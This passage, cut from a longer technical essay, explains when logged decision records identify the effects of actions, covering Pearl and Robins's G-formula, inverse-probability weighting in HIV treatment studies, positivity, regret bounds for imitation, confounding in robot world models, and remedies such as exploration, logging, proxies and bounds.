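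The threshold at which harm begins can be hard to predict. Russo simulates 100 slot machines. One reliably pays about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds pick out the reliable machine and beat the faithful definition. When the threshold is very high, the erratic machines exceed it more often than the reliable one does, so they are favored and the average reward falls.

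The guarantee also requires the new policy to have the inputs that the old one acted on. In the example with the prize and the frog, the expert always succeeds, so conditioning on success removes none of its trajectories. An imitator without the expert's knowledge will still succeed only half the time. Its failures come from confounding rather than luck, so changing the definition of success will not prevent them.

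## Whether records can reveal the effects of actions

The imitator's problem does not show up in the expert's records, because the expert opens the right box every time. Similarly, even if a planner should use the interventional conditional, p(reward | do(actions)), the records may not determine it. The hockey coach's records, for example, fit two versions of the game that differ in what happens when the coach orders a shot.

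An interventional quantity is identifiable if we can compute it from the distribution of recorded data and causal assumptions. We can prove that a quantity is not identifiable by finding two causal models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of records but give different values for the quantity. More records of the same kind would improve our estimate of the distribution, but we could never use them to determine which model is true.

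### A treatment that looks harmful

In *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables*, a 1995 paper put online in 2013, Pearl and Robins (2013) ask when we can evaluate a plan of several actions from records of other people's decisions. In their example, doctors treating AIDS patients prescribe two doses of a drug, x₁ and then x₂. Between the two, some patients develop pneumonia (z), and the second doctor takes this into account when choosing x₂.

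In the example, doctors can treat pneumonia, so it does not itself affect survival (y). But it is a sign of a weak immune system, which does affect survival and is missing from the records. The records also omit the patient's earlier history of pneumonia, which the first doctor used to choose x₁.

Suppose that half of the patients fall ill after the first treatment. Doctors then give the second treatment to 80 percent of the ill patients and 20 percent of the well ones. Among 1,000 patients, the results are as follows:

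| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the second treatment | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Survivors among them | 200 (50%) | 90 (90%) | 290 (58%) |
| Did not receive it | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Survivors among them | 40 (40%) | 320 (80%) | 360 (72%) |

The treatment raises survival by 10 percentage points among both ill and well patients. But recorded survival is lower with the treatment (0.58) than without it (0.72), because most of the patients who received it were ill. Survival would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 if every patient received the treatment, and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60 if nobody did.

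### Pearl and Robins's theorem

This calculation used the illness but not the immune system or the earlier history. Pearl and Robins's theorem gives conditions under which such a shortcut is valid. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the actions in order, and let Y be the outcome. For each action Xₖ, we look for a set Zₖ of recorded variables that satisfies two conditions:

1. Xₖ does not influence any variable in Zₖ, either directly or through other variables.
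2. Y ⫫ Xₖ | X₁, …, Xₖ₋₁, Z₁, …, Zₖ in the graph that remains after we delete all arrows out of Xₖ and all arrows into the later actions Xₖ₊₁, …, Xₙ.

The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of". Deleting the arrows out of Xₖ removes the action's own effect, so any remaining association with the outcome must come from a shared cause. The plan will fix the later actions, so the arrows into them are also deleted. The second condition therefore requires the earlier actions and the chosen variables to account for all association between Xₖ and the outcome that is not an effect of Xₖ.

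If such sets exist, the plan's effect is identifiable and equals

p(y | do(x₁), …, do(xₙ)) = Σ p(y | z₁, …, zₙ, x₁, …, xₙ) · ∏ₖ p(zₖ | z₁, …, zₖ₋₁, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all values of z₁, …, zₙ. This is Robins's G-formula.

In the medical example, Z₁ can be empty and Z₂ contains the illness. The first dose and the illness share a hidden cause, the patient's earlier history. This does not matter for survival, because the illness affects survival only through the second dose, which the plan will set. The second dose and survival also share a cause, a weak immune system, which leads to illness and therefore to treatment. Conditioning on the illness removes this link.

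The proof for two treatments takes three steps:

p(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = p(y | x₁, do(x₂))

= Σ_z p(y | x₁, z, do(x₂)) · p(z | x₁, do(x₂))

= Σ_z p(y | x₁, z, x₂) · p(z | x₁).

The first line uses condition 2 for the first dose, and the second line averages over the illness. The third uses condition 2 for the second dose. It also uses condition 1, because the second dose comes too late to affect the illness. Everything in the last line is available from the records.

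The MDP formula is a special case in which Zₖ is the state just before the action. Condition 1 holds because the action cannot influence that state, and condition 2 holds because the behavior policy depends only on the state. By the Markov property, each state factor simplifies to p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), and the outcome factor simplifies to p(r | s, a) for the last state and action. With s₀ given, this leaves the product of transition and reward factors from the derivation section.

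The theorem also applies when the records omit part of the state, such as the immune system here. These records even omit one of the inputs to the first decision, so they don't meet Schulte and Poupart's condition that we know every parent of the action.

However, the theorem requires a causal graph, which we can't get from the records. Suppose pneumonia could kill patients. The hidden history would then influence both the first dose and, through pneumonia, survival. We could not fix this by including pneumonia in Z₁, because the first dose affects pneumonia. The theorem would no longer apply, although the records could be identical.

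An unnecessary variable in the set for an early action can make it impossible to find a set for a later action. Pearl and Robins prove that this never happens if each set is minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of it would work. A computer can therefore check the actions one by one without backtracking. A failed check doesn't prove that the effect is unidentifiable, since some effects can be identified only by methods that use variables the action influences.

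### Why ordinary adjustment can fail

A more familiar approach is to compare patients with the same recorded characteristics. This fails if earlier treatment affects a characteristic that then influences later treatment.

In the medical example, suppose that 70 percent of patients would fall ill without the first treatment, instead of 50 percent, and that survival rates among the ill and among the well would stay the same. If everyone also got the second treatment, survival would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62 without the first treatment and 0.70 with it. But an analyst who compared ill patients only with other ill patients, and well patients only with other well patients, would find no benefit from the first treatment, because it improves survival only by making illness less common, and the comparison holds illness fixed.

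*Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) describes this problem in records of 2,178 HIV-positive men. Over a median follow-up of nearly six years, 1,296 of the men started the drug zidovudine and 750 died. Men with few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, were more likely to start the drug and to die. The drug also affected their later CD4 counts.

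Hernán and colleagues weighted the records instead of using the G-formula directly. They weighted each man's record for a month in inverse proportion to the probability that someone with his medical history would have received the treatment he did. In the two-treatment example, each ill patient who got the second treatment counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, and each well patient who got it counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The 400 ill patients therefore count as 500, as do the 100 well patients. Survival in this reweighted group is (250 + 450)/1,000 = 0.70, which matches the G-formula's result. The two methods always agree when data are plentiful and there are only a few possible histories.

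Edmonds, Yotebieng and colleagues (2011) used the same approach in *The Effect of Highly Active Antiretroviral Therapy* to study 790 HIV-infected children in Kinshasa, 619 of whom started combination therapy. Both studies report the death rate with treatment divided by the rate without it, so a ratio below 1 means the death rate was lower with treatment. The brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals.

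| Analysis | Zidovudine in men | Combination therapy in children |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 (3.0–4.3) | 1.38 (0.84–2.27) |
| Adjustment for measurements at the start | 2.3 (1.9–2.8) | 0.73 (0.41–1.31) |
| Ordinary adjustment for later measurements too | 0.4 (0.3–0.5) | 0.67 (0.37–1.21) |
| Weighting | 0.7 (0.6–1.0) | 0.25 (0.06–0.95) |

Without adjustment, the men on zidovudine appear to die at 3.6 times the rate of those not on it, but the weighted estimate is a 30 percent reduction in the death rate. The ordinary adjustment also favors the drug, but Hernán and colleagues point out that its result of 0.4 has no causal interpretation. The ordinary adjustment gives a lower figure than weighting for the men and a higher one for the children, so an analyst can't correct it by assuming a known direction of bias.

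The children's study is weaker evidence of a reversal. A simpler comparison of death rates, which did not adjust for the time since a child entered care, already gave a ratio of 0.54 in favor of treatment. The weighted estimate also varied with the details of the analysis, falling to 0.17 without a correction for how often children visited the clinic. But Edmonds and colleagues note that a study of children in the United States, which used a method suited to the same problem, found a very similar ratio of 0.24.

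Both analyses assume that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and death. Hernán and colleagues say this assumption cannot be tested with the data and is never exactly true in practice.

### Hidden inputs and missing actions

The two main obstacles to identification are that the behavior policy may have used inputs missing from the records and that it may never have taken some of the actions we want to evaluate. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) gives a minimal example of each.

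In the first example, a demonstrator sees a signal that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and picks the action with the same number. The records omit the signal. In one environment, the outcome equals the action, and in another it equals the signal. In both environments, half of the records show action 0 with outcome 0, and half show action 1 with outcome 1. But if we set the action to 1, the outcome will always be 1 in the first environment and will be 1 only half the time in the second.

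In Yu's other example, the demonstrator always takes action 0 and gets outcome 0. Action 1 would also give 0 in one environment but would give 1 in the other, and the records are the same in both. Because the demonstrator never takes action 1, the example violates positivity, the condition that the behavior policy sometimes takes each relevant action in each relevant situation.

Positivity concerns combinations of actions and situations, so it can fail even if every action is common. If doctors gave the second treatment to every ill patient and to 20 percent of well patients, the records would contain many patients who didn't get it, but none of them would be ill. We could still compute the effect of giving it to everyone, but not the effect of giving it to nobody.

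Estimates become unreliable when some treatments are very unlikely for people with a particular history. In the zidovudine study, one man's estimated probability of receiving the treatment he did over 24 months was 0.002, so weighting him by the inverse of that probability would count him as 500 men. Hernán and colleagues instead divided a probability based only on each man's treatment history and initial measurements by the original probability. The resulting treatment weights at 24 months ranged from 0.14 to 6.67.

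Long histories make the problem worse. The median probability of a man's own treatment history fell from 0.68 after 24 months to 0.02 after 84 months. The problem is smaller in an MDP with a fully recorded state, because the records only have to cover each state and action, not every history. But the plan may still lead to states the behavior policy rarely visited.

### How much a learner can lose

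Yu derives a lower bound on regret from the second obstacle. The demonstrator always takes action 0, which gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in a good environment and 0 in a bad one.

The records are identical in the two environments, so anyone who learns only from records must behave the same way in both. Suppose the learner takes action 1 with probability p. Its regret is

(1 − p)/2 in the good environment and p/2 in the bad one.

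These add up to 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. A learner minimizes its worst-case regret by tossing a coin, which gives a regret of exactly 1/4 in either environment. A perfect imitator always takes action 0, so its regret is 1/2 in the good environment and 0 in the bad one.

A single trial of action 1 reveals the environment, and the learner can then choose the better action with no regret. Yu does not count the reward lost in the trial itself, which in the bad environment is the 1/2 that action 0 would have given. One trial is enough only because the rewards are certain, and the learner would need more if they were noisy.

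The bound applies even to a learner with unlimited records and computing power, but it depends on judging learners by their worst case. The records can't show which environment is more likely, but someone with good reason from elsewhere to think the good one more likely would choose action 1 and expect to do better than the demonstrator.

A planner can sometimes avoid regret even when the records do not identify the effects of its actions. Suppose the outcome in Yu's example with the hidden signal is the reward. Action 1 then has an expected reward of 1 in the first environment and 1/2 in the second, while action 0 has an expected reward of 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Action 1 is at least as good in both, so a planner can choose it without knowing which environment it is in.

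### When robot logs are enough

Research on world models for robots has brought both obstacles back into view. A world model, in this context, is a learned model that predicts what will follow a robot's actions. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, prove that a logged transition has the same distribution as an interventional one,

p(next state | history, action) = p(next state | history, do(action)),

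under four assumptions:

- **Consistency:** when the robot took an action in the log, the result was the one that setting this action would have produced.
- **Positivity:** the log contains the action in the relevant situation.
- **Modularity:** setting the action replaces the rule that chose it and changes no other mechanism.
- **No hidden confounding:** given the recorded history, the choice of action is independent of what each possible action would lead to.

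The robot can predict the effects of its actions without knowing everything about its surroundings. Suppose the log doesn't contain the friction of a table, and the controller that collected the data couldn't measure it either. Then the controller's choice of action provides no information about the friction beyond what is already in the recorded history, so the prediction will be uncertain but not confounded. If a human operator could feel the friction through the controls and adjusted each push accordingly, the prediction would be confounded unless the log included the forces the operator felt.

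Yang, Sun and Zhao also point out that, even when all four assumptions hold, the log determines the distribution of outcomes for each action but not how the outcomes of two actions are related in the same situation. Suppose two ways of gripping an object each succeed half the time. They might succeed on exactly the same objects, or one might succeed only where the other fails. The difference matters for working out how often a change of grip would turn a success into a failure, but it doesn't affect a planner that maximizes expected reward.

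Yu and colleagues think fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robots meet the conditions for learning from logs, because the logs record the information the controller had and the actions it took. They are more skeptical about models that learn from videos of people. These videos don't record the actions, so another learned model has to infer them from the movement on the screen. The videos also don't show everything the people knew.

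Inferred actions can mislead when the outcome of an action affects how it is labeled. Suppose people push 100 boxes, and 30 of the boxes are stuck. A model that recognizes pushes by the movement of the box will label the 30 failed pushes as "no push". In the labeled data, pushing a box moves it every time, although the true rate is 70 percent.

Yu and colleagues argue that even resetting the scene and trying other actions does not solve this problem, because an error in translating video into actions would remain. A test then measures the translation and the world model together. They do not measure this error.

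A related design, the world-action model, first predicts a future and then infers the action that goes with it. Yu shows that if such a model learns the records perfectly and samples from what it has learned, it simply imitates the demonstrator. For a history h, future y and action a,

Σ_y p(y | h) · p(a | h, y) = p(a | h).

The right-hand side is the demonstrator's rate of choosing a. The same model could support planning, because its two parts together determine p(y | h, a) for every action in the records. But planning would require someone to fix each candidate action, compare the predicted results and justify a causal interpretation, not just predict the future before acting.

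### Models that ignore the action

A world model can also receive the action as an input and learn not to use it. Suppose the training data come from an expert who always moves a robot toward a block when the robot is far from it. The model can then predict the next position from the current one alone, since the action adds no information. When a planner evaluates moving away from the block, the model may still predict that the robot will get closer.

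*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in four simulated environments. It holds the state fixed, replaces the expert's action with other actions and measures how much the model's prediction changes. In all four environments, the predictions were less sensitive to the action where the task tightly constrained the expert's behavior. Low sensitivity can be correct, because some actions have similar effects.

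The models then received new goals. For example, a model trained on pushing a block to a target had to help an agent move around while avoiding the block. Each of the eight new tasks used positions and actions that had appeared in training, but rarely or never in the same combinations.

To separate errors in predicting movement from errors in interpreting images, Nam and colleagues also trained models that received the true positions of the relevant objects. Results depended on whether the new task involved contact between objects:

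| Models given the true state | Movement through free space | Tasks with contact |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on the new goal | Rose far less, and sometimes fell | Often rose 10-fold to 1,000-fold |
| Planning success | Stayed the same or improved | Fell consistently |

These models had the relevant state as an input, so hidden inputs probably don't explain the errors. A failure of positivity seems more likely, since the models had to predict the effects of actions in situations where the expert hardly ever took them.

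The success in free space shows that a model can sometimes work without full coverage. Suppose a robot and a block can each be in any of 100 positions, and the robot has four actions. There are 40,000 combinations, but if the block's position doesn't affect how the robot moves through empty space, the data only has to cover the 400 combinations of robot position and action. The model still has to learn that the block's position doesn't matter, and this stops being true when the robot touches the block.

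Models that worked from images usually did worse on the new goals than those given the true state. In an environment with two connected rooms, their prediction error was lower on the new goal, but planning with them was less successful. A low average prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a model is good enough to plan with.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is randomized exploration. If chance alone determines an action, no hidden variable can influence the choice, and every action with nonzero probability will eventually appear in the records. The designer also knows each action's probability, so it doesn't have to be estimated for the weights.

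The reward lost by randomizing actions depends on how much the behavior policy gained from its knowledge. In the medical example, deciding the second treatment by coin toss would give an average survival of 0.65, the same as under the doctors' own choices. The treatment helps ill and well patients equally, so the doctors gained nothing by favoring the ill. In the forest, choosing by coin toss would lower the 90/10 agent's average reward by 0.3 per visit.

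An agent that explores less often loses less reward but gathers less data on the actions that matter most. If it normally runs from every grizzly and chooses at random between running and hugging on 2 percent of visits, it will hug only about 10 of the next 1,000 grizzlies it meets.

Logging the inputs to the behavior policy is usually easier than running an experiment. If the hospital records each patient's illness, an analyst can compute the correct survival rates of 0.70 and 0.60 without changing anyone's treatment. For an artificial agent, the designer may only need to log a backdoor variable such as the intended action. Logging is harder when people choose the actions, because they may not know or report everything that influenced them.

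Logging more inputs can also reveal a lack of positivity. In Yu's example with the hidden signal, both actions seem well covered when the signal isn't logged. Adding the signal to the records shows that action 1 never occurs when the signal is 0. The two environments still produce identical records, so we still can't determine the action's effect. To do that, we need records that include what the demonstrator saw, and the demonstrator must have responded to the same inputs in more than one way.

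If the hidden input itself is unavailable, a proxy variable, meaning an imperfect measurement of it, may help. Suppose the hospital has no record of illness, but has the results of a test that is wrong for 20 percent of patients. The errors are unrelated to treatment and survival. Of the 500 treated patients, 340 test positive. If i of them were really ill, then

0.8i + 0.2(500 − i) = 340,

so i = 400. The same calculation for survivors, and then for untreated patients, recovers the whole table and the correct survival rates.

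This requires an accurate value for the test's error rate. An analyst who treated the test as perfect would get 0.61 with treatment and 0.69 without it, and one who assumed an error rate of 10 percent instead of 20 would get 0.63 and 0.67. Both pairs are still in the wrong order. The calculation also amplifies random errors in the data, because it divides by the difference between the test's rates of positive results among ill and well patients.

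A planner can also do without an exact answer and calculate bounds. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the behavior policy took action a in a share f of cases, and that the average reward in those cases was m. We know nothing about what a would have done in the other cases, so the interventional value can be anything from

fm to fm + (1 − f).

In the medical example, if the hospital recorded neither the illness nor a proxy for it, the probability of survival could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.79 with the second treatment and from 0.36 to 0.86 without it. The true values of 0.70 and 0.60 are inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap too much to show which choice is better. For a long plan that matches only 5 percent of recorded runs, the range would cover 95 percent of the scale. Narrowing these ranges requires further assumptions.

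Bounds are more useful in Yu's hidden-signal example. Action 1 must be worth at least 1/2 and action 0 at most 1/2, so the planner can choose action 1 without an experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues discuss causal offline-to-online learning, in which an agent first learns what it can from records and then experiments. If the records are confounded, the agent needs a method that accounts for this. Otherwise, it would start its experiments with the same false beliefs as the hockey coach.
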